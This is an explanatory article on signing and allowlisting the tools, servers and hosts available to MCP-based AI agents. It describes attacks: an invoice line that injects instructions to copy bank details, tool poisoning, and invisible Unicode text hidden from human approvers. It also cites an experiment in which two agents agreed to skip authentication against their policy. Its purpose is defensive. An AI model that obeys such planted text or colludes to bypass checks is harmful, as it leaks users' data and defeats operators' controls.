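# Attesting the tools, APIs and hosts that AI agents may use

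## What does it mean to attest an agent's tools and hosts?

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called the agent runtime, that carries out the model's requests, such as searching a mailbox or downloading a file. Each function the model can request is a tool, and a program that provides tools, on the same machine or over a network, is a tool server. An agent with access to mail, accounts and the open internet can do serious damage by mistake or under a stranger's influence. Its operator can restrict it with an allowlist, which names the tools, programming interfaces (APIs) and network hosts the agent may use. The runtime refuses anything not on the list. Attesting the list, or something on it, means making a signed statement about it that another party can check.

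People who rely on such a restriction often cannot see it working. An auditor or a customer may have only the operator's word that the agent cannot send mail or contact an unknown server. A signed statement is better evidence, but only of a specific claim, and understanding that claim requires knowing the path a tool call takes.

### How an agent calls a tool

Most of the work on this subject concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agent runtimes use to discover and call tools. The US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard and traces its popularity to Anthropic's open-source framework of November 2024. In their release announcement of 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main development kits. MCP's documents,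 such as *Architecture* (2026), use "host" for the agent runtime, but here a host is always a network destination, with a domain name or an address.

*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes how an agent's runtime finds and calls tools. The runtime sends a server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool, which includes a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema that specifies the tool's arguments. The runtime places these definitions in the text that the model reads. To call a tool, the model produces its name and arguments, for instance `get_weather` and "New York". The runtime sends them to the server in a `tools/call` request, the server runs the function, and the runtime passes the result back to the model, which reads it before choosing what to do next.

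The model learns what a tool does from the server that offers it. The server can change its list of tools, and should notify subscribed runtimes when it does. Each list also includes a hint about how long a runtime may keep its copy (five minutes in the specification's example). A tool's name alone doesn't identify it reliably, because MCP expects names to be unique only within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`.

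Nothing in this sequence decides whether the agent may make the call. When Microsoft introduced a product for that purpose in April 2026, it described the missing piece as a checkpoint before execution that decides whether this agent may use this tool, with these arguments, at that moment. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) points out that a runtime that exposes whatever a server lists has in effect accepted every tool on that server, including the ones its owner adds later.

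The July 2026 revision also changes where a check can go. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the revision removes the opening handshake and the session, so a runtime that used to vet a server once, at the start of a session, no longer has an obvious point at which to do so. Each HTTP request now carries the tool's name in a header, where a gateway (a program between the agent and its tools that permits or refuses each call) can read it without parsing the message.

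The name of a tool also does not determine which host a call reaches. A tool that fetches web pages takes the address as an argument, so permission to use it is permission to contact any host on the internet unless the addresses are restricted. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks permission for the tool and for the address separately. Even if a user may use the fetching tool, an empty list of permitted addresses blocks every fetch. An allowlist therefore needs entries for hosts as well as for tools.

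### The invoice agent

Consider a company whose agent handles supplier invoices. It reads incoming mail, compares each invoice with the accounts and drafts a reply, which an employee then reads and sends. The agent runs under version 17 of the company's allowlist, which permits:

- `search_mail` and `create_draft` on one mail server;
- read-only calls to the API at `ledger.example`;
- downloads from `packages.example`.

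The mail server also offers tools for sending and deleting messages. The runtime blocks these tools because they are not on the list. Only the company's security officer may issue the list.

This is close to a real deployment. Metere wanted an agent to use Google's Gmail server, but connecting it in the obvious way would have given the model access to all of the server's tools, perhaps including one that empties the mailbox. Metere instead limited the agent to a closed list of tools for reading and drafting email. If the model requests any other tool, the runtime refuses before sending anything over the network.

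### What a signature adds

An allowlist can't restrict an agent that can edit it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a design in which the operator, not the agent, registers the list. Ordinary code rejects any call outside the list in under a millisecond, without consulting the model. This protects the operator, but convincing anyone else that the list is enforced, or detecting tampering, requires cryptography.

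A digest is a short string (256 bits with SHA-256) that a program computes from a file or message. Changing one character of the input gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same digest. The security officer can therefore record the digest of what she approved and later check whether a file or message still matches it. The digest alone doesn't show who computed it.

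A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key signed a particular document. The signer computes it from the private key, which she keeps secret, and the exact bytes of the document. Anyone with the matching public key, which she publishes, can then check the signature. The signer and the verifier must use the same bytes, so Metere's format sorts a document's fields before signing. Otherwise, a harmless difference in their order would make a good signature fail. A valid signature does not show that the signer was authorized to sign or that the document is true.

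The trust root determines who has authority to sign. It is the set of public keys that a verifier accepts as a starting point, along with what each key may be used to certify. The verifier is whatever checks the signature, such as the runtime, a gateway or an auditor's software. In Metere's system, the trust root assigns each key the sensitivity levels it may certify, and the runtime rejects a document that claims any other level, even if the signature is valid. In the stricter edition, the runtime also locks the trust root at startup so that nobody can add a key while the agent is running.

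An attestation is a signed statement about a tool, a server, a list or a running program that another party can check. Many attestations record somebody's declaration. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), the operator signs a manifest of what makes up an approved tool, including its executable, its settings and the services it calls. Others can then hold the operator to the manifest, but the signature is still valid if the operator forgets to list a setting that alters the tool's behaviour. Other attestations rely on hardware. In remote attestation, the platform signs a hash of the program it loaded, and an outsider compares that hash with the expected one.

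Signing is useful when a statement passes to someone with reason to doubt it, but it is not always worthwhile. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation that compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with the approved versions, all inside one process. The simulation leaves the results unsigned. The paper's reason is that no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement.

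Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, consider attesting an agent's whole set of tools at startup. This would show that nobody had tampered with the tools since they were approved and signed, but any flaw in the code when it was signed would remain, and the tools might still be wrong for the task. Assurance of their quality depends on how carefully somebody reviewed the code before signing.

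### Four claims behind one signature

Suppose an auditor receives version 17 of the invoice agent's allowlist with a valid signature. It is easy to read four claims into it:

1. The list came from the person entitled to issue it.
2. Each item is the one that she approved.
3. The list is the one that the runtime enforces.
4. The approval still stands.

Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

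A list can have the right entries but the wrong issuer. For example, a security officer reviews and approves every entry, but before she signs, a contractor assembles the entries into version 17 and signs it with a company key meant for test systems. The runtime accepts a valid signature from any company key, so it enforces the list. The officer still approves of every entry, but the contractor had no authority to issue the list and could add a host tomorrow in the same way. A trust root that ties each key to a purpose would have prevented this.

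An item on a properly signed list can still become unsafe. Suppose that after the officer signs version 17, the owner of the mail server changes the code of `create_draft` so that it also copies every draft to an outside address. The name still matches the list, so the runtime allows the calls. The NSA describes a similar demonstration against WhatsApp, in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. It adds that an approved server can often change its capabilities without new approval. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing a digest of the tool's current definition with the approved digest before every call. Because the definition does not include the tool's code, the paper also proposes checking digests of the software the tool depends on.

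Enforcement can fail even when nobody changes the list. Suppose an engineer trying to fix a failed download restarts the runtime with a configuration that permits every host, then forgets to change it back. Version 17 of the list is authentic and unchanged, and its approval is still in force, but the agent can connect to any host. Metere's software allows a milder form of this by design. With the same signed document, its open mode turns a failed check of a server into a warning and lets the runtime proceed, while its strict mode refuses the connection.

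Finally, the approval itself can be withdrawn. Suppose a reviewer discovers a flaw that `create_draft` has always had, and on Monday the officer withdraws her approval. The tool is still byte for byte what she approved, and her signature on version 17 is still genuine. The runtime has not received the withdrawal, so it keeps enforcing the list. Signatures do not expire on their own. In Metere's system, a signing key can have an end date but the signed document has none, and Metere leaves freshness (evidence that a statement is recent enough to rely on) and revocation (withdrawing an approval early) to future work. The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks once, when a request first enters the system, so it would miss a withdrawal that came a minute later.

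### Who might attack the arrangement

The invoice agent's model reads text that strangers can send it. Prompt injection is hostile text that gets a model to follow instructions as though they came from its user or operator. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) examines the indirect form, in which a remote attacker plants the text in a source that a tool will later read. The attacker doesn't need control over the tool server, the runtime or the model's weights. For example, an invoice could contain a line telling the agent to search the mailbox for bank details and copy them into a draft, using two tools that are both on the allowlist.

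Written rules for the model do not reliably prevent this. Microsoft tested 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, with safety instructions as the only protection, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67% on the adversarial prompts. The exact figure deserves little weight because the test was small and run in-house by a company that offers a remedy. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which, in one run, two agents agreed to skip authentication in one direction, against their stated policy. Metere accordingly assumes that an attacker controls part of what the model reads, and trusts the runtime and its trust root, never the model.

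A tool server may be hostile from the start, or an attacker may take over an honest one. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attack called tool poisoning. The server returns tool definitions with hidden instructions, the runtime stores them without validation, and the model, reading them alongside the user's request, calls a tool with arguments that leak data. The attack can also expose data held on other servers. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the runtime had also connected to an honest server, and the malicious definitions caused messages to leak from it. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% told readers to run code straight from a GitHub address with no integrity check, which makes it easy to install a hostile server. The survey measured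 this exposure and did not count actual attacks.

The operator may misstate its own controls. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who claims to run a public safeguard but skips, alters or misconfigures it. Users of the remote agent cannot detect this, so the design aims to protect them from the operator. Metere treats the operator's runtime as trustworthy because that design protects the operator from servers and strangers. An auditor of the invoice agent is in the users' position. Since he doubts the company's runtime, its logs give him little assurance.

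Finally, the network may delay messages or replay old ones. An attacker who can hold back traffic could keep version 18 of the allowlist from reaching the runtime, and one with a stored copy of version 16 could present it with its signature intact. The NSA recommends that MCP messages carry expiry times and replay protection, which a signature alone does not provide. Metere's own tests showed a related weakness in an earlier verifier, which did not tie a server's signed document to the server's address, so another server could have presented it. The current format can include the permitted addresses in the signed text.

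Metere assumes that none of these attackers can sign without a private key from the trust root. If someone steals the security officer's key, a version 18 forged with it will pass the same signature checks as the real one.

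## How is a permitted tool identified?

Version 17 of the invoice agent's allowlist permits `search_mail` on one mail server. To enforce that entry, the runtime must check that the `search_mail` it finds today is the tool the security officer approved. How it can check depends on what she recorded. An entry can give a tool's name, its server's address or certificate, its publisher's key, or a digest of its definition or code. Each of these can be used to detect some substitutions but not others.

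Identifying a tool by name alone offers the least protection. The runtime can refuse a request for `delete_message` because that name is not on the list, but it cannot distinguish the permitted `search_mail` from a hostile server's tool with the same name.

Adding the server's address to a tool's entry lets the runtime reject an impostor at another address. When the runtime connects to an `https` address, the server presents a TLS certificate, which ties a domain name to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The certificate remains valid even if the server's owner changes the tool or an intruder takes over the machine. The entry should usually give the domain name rather than the digest of one certificate, because servers replace their certificates regularly. A local server usually has no certificate to check, because the runtime starts the server and exchanges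 messages with it over a pipe.

If the entry gives a publisher's key, the runtime accepts anything with that publisher's valid signature. An intruder on the mail server who lacks the key cannot get an altered definition accepted. The publisher can also issue updates without waiting for a new allowlist, but this means the officer has approved versions she has never seen. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, point out that a signature proves who published a program's exact bytes, but not what they do when they run.

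A digest ties the entry to a single version, but it doesn't show who made the tool or which server is offering it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes an attacker who copies the name, description and schema of a document scanner and claims to be its publisher. The paper proposes signatures to prevent this, since the attacker doesn't have the publisher's key. However, an attacker can copy the exact definition along with its signature, and the copy will have the same digest as the original. So the runtime also has to check that the signed definition came from the right server.

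All of this assumes that the runtime has already approved the connection to the server. Metere's system bases that approval on a signed statement about the server as a whole, and Metere leaves clearing individual tools to future work.

### Signing a definition step by step

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that MCP has no built-in way to check whether a tool's definition, code or behaviour has changed since it was approved. Several proposals would add a check for definitions by having the publisher sign them.

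The publisher first chooses which fields to sign, and the proposals differ on this. Bhatt and colleagues' Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) covers the name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) covers the name, description and input schema, and optionally the web address from which the author serves the tool. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* presents the Canonical Tool Manifest Specification (CTMS), which covers seven fields, including a tool's annotations. One annotation is a hint that the tool only reads data. If a server removes that hint, the digest changes under CTMS but not under MCPS, although Sharif's abstract describes the signature as covering the full tool object.

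Next, the publisher's software puts the chosen fields into canonical form, a single agreed way of writing them, so that signer and verifier use the same bytes. Sorting the fields is not enough, because JSON, the text format of MCP's definitions, also allows differences in spacing and in numbers. For example, Sharif notes that Python writes a number as `1.0` where Node.js writes `1`. RFC 8785, a specification for canonical JSON, sorts the fields by name, strips the spaces between elements, and fixes how to write numbers and special characters. A schema may also contain pointers to definitions kept elsewhere. Before putting the fields into canonical form, CTMS replaces each pointer with the text it refers to, so that the digest covers that text.

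If the publisher signs three fields, the canonical form of `search_mail` might be this single line:

```
{"description":"Find messages that match a query.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"query":{"type":"string"}},"required":["query"],"type":"object"},"name":"search_mail"}
```

The software computes the line's SHA-256 digest, D1, then signs the line with the publisher's private key. The server sends the signature to runtimes along with the definition.

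To verify the definition, the runtime extracts the same fields, rebuilds the canonical line and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. That key must come from the runtime's trust root. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a false definition and supply the matching public key.

Finally, the runtime pins the tool by storing the digest under the server's address and the tool's name. Whenever it fetches the definition again, it computes a new digest and compares the two. Pinning the digest is better than pinning the signature, because one definition can have several valid signatures. In the signature scheme that MCPS uses, if (*r*, *s*) is a valid signature, so is (*r*, *n* − *s*), where *n* is a constant of the scheme. Sharif requires signers to use the smaller of *s* and *n* − *s*.

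Under MCPS, a runtime that has no stored digest accepts the first one it receives, a practice known as trust on first use. This can reveal later changes to a tool's definition, but not a definition that was hostile from the start. The invoice agent can avoid this problem because the officer can put D1 in the allowlist before the runtime contacts the mail server.

### A new parameter and new code

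Suppose the mail server's owner adds an optional parameter, `forward_to`, to `search_mail`. The list of properties in the canonical line now begins with `"forward_to":{"type":"string"}`, so the digest changes from D1 to D2. Existing calls still work because the parameter is optional, and the name and certificate haven't changed. But the tool can now send mail as well as search it, which the officer wanted to prevent.

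*Tool Metadata Poisoning* has a similar example, in which a weather tool gains a parameter whose description contains a request for the user's recent messages. In a demonstration, the software accompanying CTMS rejected this change and three others because each produced a new digest. This result follows from how digests work, so the demonstration checks the software but gives no evidence of how often such attacks occur.

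Suppose the owner changes only the code, so that it copies every search result to an outside address. The digest of the definition is still D1, because the signed text never included the code. A digest of the code would change. In the table below, C1 to C4 stand for four different code digests.

| Event | Name | Server's certificate | Publisher's signature | Definition digest | Code digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
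| The officer approves the tool | `search_mail` | valid for the approved address | valid | D1 | C1 |
| The owner adds `forward_to` | same | same | valid, if the publisher signs again | D2 | C2 |
| The owner replaces only the code | same | same | valid | D1 | C3 |
| A hostile server copies the signed definition | same | for another address | valid | D1 | C4 |

The code digest is the only column that differs in all three of the later rows, and a runtime often cannot check it.

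### ETDI and MCPS

ETDI adds version numbers to the basic procedure. The publisher must issue a new signed version for any change to the definition. When a user approves a tool, the runtime stores its version, digest and permissions. If the server later sends a definition with the same version number but a different digest, the runtime logs tampering and asks for approval again. It also asks for approval again if the version number is higher. If the number is lower, the runtime allows the tool, warns or blocks it, as the operator has decided in advance. Bhatt and colleagues do not specify a canonical form for the definition, so two independent implementations might compute different digests for the same tool.

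The project's design document, *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, also describes a variant based on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for access permissions. A service that authenticates publishers, called an identity provider, issues a signed token that ties a tool to its version and permissions. The runtime needs only the provider's key instead of one for every publisher, and the provider can withdraw a token centrally. But the company then depends on the provider to match each tool to the publisher that owns it.

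Bhatt and colleagues describe a dangerous change after approval that ETDI could miss. The provider of a wallpaper tool alters the code on its server so that the tool also uploads financial documents, but still presents it as version 1.0. If the tool's definition is unchanged, its signature and digest still match. ETDI lets a publisher include a digest of the tool's API contract, a machine-readable description of the requests that the service behind the tool accepts. This digest would expose a change to the contract, but the provider could start uploading documents without changing the contract. An identity provider would not detect the new behavior either, because it issues tokens and does not run the tool.

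The paper reports no measurements of ETDI. Version 1.0.1 of a separate Python package, *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, implements ETDI and makes its protections optional so that existing servers continue to work.

To guard against copied definitions, MCPS allows the signed text to include the author's web address. A server at another address can still copy the definition, but it cannot substitute its own address without breaking the signature. A publisher who wants other people to host the tool may leave the address out, and the runtime then skips the address check. MCPS requires tool signatures only at the upper two of its five trust levels.

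The draft's pinning procedure also has a weakness. The server sends the digest in a separate field outside the signed text, and the runtime compares this received value with the pinned one. The listed steps do not include computing the digest from the definition, so a publisher could change a definition, sign it again and send the old digest with it. A runtime that followed the steps literally would not detect the change. Runtimes should therefore always compute the digest themselves. The signing date is also outside the signed text, so it is not reliable evidence of when the publisher signed.

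These details may change because MCPS is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. It is an individual submission, not a standard. Sharif issued the first version on 14 March 2026 and a second on 21 August. The second version's header gives its expiry date as 22 February 2027, but a paragraph left over from the first version still gives 14 September 2026.

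### Code on local and remote servers

To detect a change from C1 to C3, someone has to examine the code. This is possible for a local server, which runs on the operator's own machine. It often comes as a container image, a package that holds a program and the other software it needs. The runtime can compute the image's digest and compare that digest with the one on the allowlist before starting the image.

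Many people do not fix the version in this way. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified*, a company blog post from June 2025, describes how users commonly start MCP servers with commands such as `npx`, which download code when they run. Two launches a week apart may therefore run different programs. Even a fixed image can behave differently if it fetches more code after it starts. *MCP-38* describes a server that loads its main functions from an outside content network, where someone can replace them without changing the image.

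A matching digest shows that the operator has the same image as before, but not where the image came from. Build provenance is a signed statement that links a digest to the software's source code and build process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that includes a common format for these statements. Each statement has a subject, which identifies the software, and a predicate, which contains claims about how it was built.

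Sigstore is a service for signing such statements without a long-lived private key that somebody could steal. The publisher, or an automated build job, logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate tied to that identity and records the signature in a public log, which allows additions but not deletions. A verifier can check the signer's identity, such as a particular build job in a particular repository.

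Stacklok built this check into ToolHive, its program for running MCP servers in containers. For GitHub's MCP server, ToolHive's registry records the expected source repository, build workflow, build environment and certificate issuer. Before starting the server, ToolHive gets the image's digest, looks for signed statements about it, verifies the signatures and compares the statements with the expected values. An image that an attacker builds from altered code on his own computer fails the comparison even if it has the right name. By default, though, ToolHive only warned about a failure, and the operator had to choose a stricter setting to block the server.

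The officer could put either the expected repository and workflow or the digest of one image in the allowlist. If she lists the repository and workflow, the runtime accepts each new official release automatically, whereas with a digest she must approve each release. In either case, provenance is not a review of the source code, so if someone adds a back door to the official repository, the official workflow will build it and produce accurate provenance for it. Some publishers supply no provenance. For example, PyPI, the main package index for Python, lists none for either file in the ETDI package.

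The runtime normally cannot examine a remote server's code, because it receives only definitions and results over the network and has no access to the machine that produced them. The mail server's owner could publish source code, an image with digest C1, and valid provenance, then run different code. Asking the server for its code digest would not help, because altered code can also reply with C1. Remote attestation can tie the reported digest to hardware, but only if the owner runs the server on a machine that supports it.

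Outsiders who can't see a tool's code could still track changes to its definition. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) suggests creating a public, append-only log of tool schemas, modelled on the logs for web certificates, and adding a field for a schema's digest to server registries. Anyone could then see when a server's published schema had changed. The paper presents both as design directions that need further work, and neither would reveal a change in the code.

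### What a person approves and what the model reads

The officer may approve a tool's definition without having seen all of it. A runtime typically shows the tool's description to a person once, in an approval window, and then passes the description to the model on every turn. MCP doesn't require the text shown to the person to match the text passed to the model.

Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested how an attacker could exploit the difference. He wrote a malicious server and connected a working client to it over the real protocol. The server used eight techniques to deliver hostile text, including through tool descriptions, input schemas, tool names and error messages. For each technique, the test recorded whether:

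- the text reached the point where a runtime would give it to the model;
- it passed a simple keyword filter;
- it was missing from a simulated approval view;
- the protocol forced a new approval after a definition changed.

All eight techniques delivered their text, and four passed the filter. The filter flagged text only if it contained both a commanding phrase and a sensitive term, such as a reference to passwords. It flagged none of 25 ordinary tool descriptions. One technique also hid its text from the approval view by using characters from the Unicode TAG block, which are valid but which common fonts do not display. A person would read a short, harmless description, while the model would also receive an instruction after it. The protocol did not force a new approval in any of the eight cases, including one where the server changed a definition after the user had approved it.

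The results were identical across three Python server libraries, although two belong to the same development kit. Rashidi represented the approval view with a function that removes invisible characters, based on an analysis of how fonts work, rather than using an actual product's window. The test therefore confirms that invisible text is still present after passing through the protocol, but does not show which products would hide it from their users. Rashidi also did not run a model, so the study does not measure how often models would obey the hidden instruction.

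He proposes making the approval view accurately reflect the bytes the model receives. The runtime should display a visible placeholder for any character its font can't show, or refuse the definition until someone removes those characters. It should also show the full text, since some approval windows cut long descriptions short.

As Rashidi notes, signing alone does not solve the problem, because a publisher can sign a definition that contains concealed text. Canonical form standardizes how the JSON is written but leaves the invisible characters in place, so the digest covers them. If the officer reads the incomplete view and records D1, every later check will succeed for the version with the hidden instruction. The runtime therefore needs to show the officer the same text that it uses to compute the digest and gives to the model. If it removes any characters, it must do so before the officer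 reads the text.

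## How does an agent's runtime decide whether to admit a tool server?

Comparing `search_mail` with its approved digest helps only if the runtime should connect to the mail server at all. A valid TLS certificate does not establish that, because, as Metere notes, `evil.example` can also have one. OAuth determines whether a user may use the server. Neither determines whether the company lets its agent take tools from that server, or how sensitive the data sent there is allowed to be.

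Metere's Attested Tool-Server Admission adds a step before the first tool call. The server publishes a short signed document about itself, and the runtime admits the server only if the document passes eight checks.

### The signed document

The runtime downloads the document from a fixed path on the server's own domain. For the invoice agent's mail server, it might look like this:

```
{
  "v": 1,
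  "id": "mail.example.tools",
  "publisher": "example-mail",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "confidential",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["mail.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "auditor-2026",
  "signature": "(signature in base64)"
}
```

The first field gives the version of the document format, and the next three identify the server, its publisher and its release. `clearance` is the highest sensitivity of data that the signer considers the server fit to handle. `signerKeyId` identifies the key that the runtime looks up, and the signature covers the canonical form of every other field shown. The list of hosts is optional, as is a further field, `verification`, in which the producer can record that it tested the server. None of the eight checks uses `verification`.

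Each sensitivity level has a numeric rank, so the runtime can compare levels. The default scale has six levels, starting with public (0), internal (1) and confidential (2). A server meets a requirement if its rank is at least the required rank. Metere also supplies scales for hospitals, financial firms and the US government, and a company can write its own.

The document contains no tool names and no digest of the server's definitions or code, so the signer vouches for a named service, regardless of which program it runs.

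### The eight checks

The runtime goes through the checks in order and refuses the server at the first failure. To pass, the server needs all of the following:

- (a) The document is well formed, and its capabilities include `mcp-server`.
- (b) It has a key identifier and a signature.
- (c) The trust root contains that key.
- (d) The key has not passed its end date, if it has one.
- (e) The trust root allows that key to vouch for the stated level.
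- (f) The signature matches the canonical text.
- (g) The stated level is at least the level that the runtime requires.
- (h) If the document lists hosts, the server's host is one of them.

Check (a) matters because Metere's software uses the same format to sign its own extensions. Without it, somebody could present a signed extension manifest as a server's document.

Checks (e) and (f) catch different ways of claiming too high a level. Suppose the trust root authorizes the mail provider's key only for "internal", and the provider signs a document with the level "confidential". The signature is genuine, but the document fails (e). Now suppose an auditor whose key is authorized for both levels signs the document at "internal", and the provider then changes the level to "confidential". The edited document passes (e) but fails (f) because the signed text has changed.

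Check (h) catches a hostile server that republishes the mail server's document word for word, but only if the document lists hosts. Otherwise the copy passes all eight checks. Metere recommends listing hosts but does not require it.

A server must pass every check, so the order of the checks can't change which servers the runtime admits, but it does affect the reason the runtime records for a rejection. Checks (c) to (e) run before the signature check, so they rely on an unauthenticated key identifier. If a log entry gives an expired signer as the reason, a forger may have entered the name of an old key, so the entry is not evidence that the key's holder signed anything.

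### What each signer may vouch for

Each record in the trust root contains a public key, its name, the levels it may vouch for and sometimes an end date. Metere's development version includes three keys. Two may vouch for levels up to "internal", and the third for levels up to "restricted-plus", the second-highest level. A company is supposed to replace these keys with ones it chooses.

For the invoice agent, the security officer might limit the mail provider's key to "internal" and allow an auditor's key up to "confidential". If the runtime requires "confidential" for mail, the provider cannot get its server admitted by signing its own document.

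Adding a key delegates a lot of authority, because its holder can then certify any number of servers, up to the permitted level, without asking the officer. The trust root limits a key by level and date, but has no field for limiting it to particular servers.

The strict edition locks the trust root so that no one can add a key while the runtime is running, but the lock doesn't prevent someone from restarting the runtime with different keys. The lock also prevents the company from removing a stolen key until the next restart.

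### Why admission does not authorize the tools

A server that passes all eight checks can still offer any tools its owner chooses, including tools added later, and its document gives a single level for all of them. If admitting a server also authorized its tools, the owner would in effect decide what the agent can do.

The runtime keeps its own entry for each server, with the server's address, the required level, the type of connection and a closed list of tools. Before each call, it looks for the tool's exact name on that list and refuses the call if the name is missing, even if the server advertises the tool.

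A server without an entry cannot receive calls at all, however good its document is. This limits the damage from an overgenerous signer.

The list contains names but no digests, so it would not detect the addition of `forward_to` to `search_mail`. Metere leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitoring program, which would store the first schema it receives for each tool after admission. An officer who wants to pin the definition she reviewed has to add its digest to the entry herself.

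Metere's software repeats the server check before every call. His proposed standard does not require this, so another company could follow the standard and check a server only when connecting.

The runtime also writes its decisions to a log in which a digest links each record to the previous one, so deleting or altering a record breaks the chain. It records admissions, refusals, warnings and the names of refused tools. None of these records contains the name of a permitted tool, so an auditor would need other logs to see what the agent did. The auditor would also need a recent digest from someone other than the company, because whoever holds the only copy of a chain can rewrite it from the beginning. Metere's log can have outside witnesses but doesn't require them.

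### Servers that publish no document

According to Metere, public MCP servers do not publish these documents, because there is no standard for them to follow. These servers include Google's Gmail server, which prompted the design.

A locally signed bridge, which is an extension to the runtime, replaces the document. It registers Google's address and the permitted tools for reading and drafting mail. When a bridge is in use, the runtime can skip all eight checks and record the connection as allowed. Metere treats the bridge's signed manifest as an equivalent check.

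This is a reasonable way to control the agent, since somebody deliberately chose the address and the tools, but it is much weaker as evidence. Google has signed nothing about its server, and only the TLS certificate shows that the runtime has reached Google. The manifest has the same signed fields as a server's document, and these do not include the list of tools. So in the one deployment that the paper follows throughout, an ordinary list of names sets the agent's limits.

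### What the tests measured

Metere reports that all 48 tests of the admission software and the Google bridge passed. Twenty were adversarial tests that used simulated servers and counted every attempt to write to the network, to detect any request sent despite a refusal.

One set of tests used 31 altered tool names, with tricks such as added spaces, lookalike letters and a second command after a semicolon. The runtime refused all 31 without sending anything, and accepted only the two names on the list. Another set used two valid documents and twelve invalid ones. Each invalid document differed from a valid one in a single respect, to show whether the intended check caught it. Both valid documents passed, and the intended check stopped each invalid one.

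In a larger campaign, a locally run Llama 3.2 model attacked each part of the system for 1,500 rounds. It produced 47,945 tool names, of which 27,025 were distinct and none was on the list. The largest recognized group, 9,012 names, used spaces or control characters, while 42 names differed from a permitted one only in capitalization. The model also produced 14,378 distinct forged documents, and the runtime refused every name and every forgery.

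We can infer very little from these totals about attacks in the field. A correct comparison refuses every name that is not on the list, however many names an attacker tries. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible for anyone, including a language model. A more inventive attacker would have made more varied attempts, but the success rate would still have been zero.

The campaign could have exposed a programming mistake, such as trimming spaces or ignoring capitals before comparing names. In JavaScript, a careless lookup can also find a built-in property called `constructor` and treat it as an entry on the list, and the hand-written tests included that name. Metere agrees that the result is not a probability of refusal, but calls it "full coverage", which goes too far because a mistake triggered by only one unusual name could go undetected after testing 27,025 others. The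 hand-written tests arguably achieved more, since they revealed that nothing tied a document to its server's address, which led to check (h).

Metere also ran a live test against Gmail. The runtime forwarded a permitted tool call and refused one that was not on the list. Because Google publishes no signed document, this tested the list and the bridge but could not test the eight checks. All these results come from Metere, whose company, Enclawed, ships the software and says it is in production use. None of the tests covers an attacker who misuses a tool that is on the list.

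### The proposal to MCP's maintainers

A signed document is useful only to runtimes that know its format. Metere therefore wants MCP to adopt his design as an optional addition, with one agreed path and one order of checks. His June 2026 paper is inconsistent about whether he has submitted the design. He writes in the section on future work that he has not, but he cites a companion proposal, SEP-2809, in the acknowledgements.

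Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, first issued on 13 June 2026, lists the proposal SEP-2809 as a draft on the agenda of MCP's Security Interest Group. The proposal is at an early stage. The group vets security proposals and passes them to whoever is responsible for the area. A working group must then sponsor a proposal and bring it to the Core Maintainers for review. The agenda also lists as an open question whether supply-chain checks belong in the protocol, the registry or a separate standard.

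The text also needs correcting before two companies could implement it independently. Under its rules, verifiers ignore fields they don't recognize, but its formal schema forbids such fields. One runtime might therefore accept a document with an extra field while another rejects it as malformed.

### What the official registry verifies

A company choosing servers might instead begin with a catalogue. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the official one, which is still in preview. The registry holds records about publicly available servers, including their names, where to find them and how to start them. The code stays in package stores such as npm and Docker Hub, or on the publisher's machines.

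The registry mainly checks whether a publisher has the right to use a name. A publisher who logs in through GitHub as `alice` can publish only under names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. A publisher who wants a name based on `example.com` has to prove control of that domain.

A second check connects the record to the package. As Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* explains, an npm package must include the server's registry name in its own metadata. For PyPI and NuGet packages, the name goes in the README, optionally in a hidden comment, and for container images it goes in a label. This prevents people from registering someone else's package as their own server. MCPB, a format for packaged servers on GitHub or GitLab, has no comparable check. The file's address must contain "mcp", and the record must include the file's SHA-256 digest. The registry does not compare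 the digest with the file, but MCP clients do before installing it.

The registry leaves security scanning to the package stores and to marketplaces that copy its records, although its maintainers can remove a malicious server by hand. A verified name therefore doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed the code, and an attacker can still open an account with a name similar to a trusted publisher's.

After a publisher releases a version, the software its record points to can change, even though the record itself cannot. The record may identify a container image by a tag such as `1.0.0`, which the image's owner can later attach to a different image, or it may give the address of a remote server. An image digest would fix the code, but the registry doesn't require one. Someone who steals a registry token for an organization's GitHub namespace can also publish and overwrite any server in it, and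 the thief's server would appear under the verified name.

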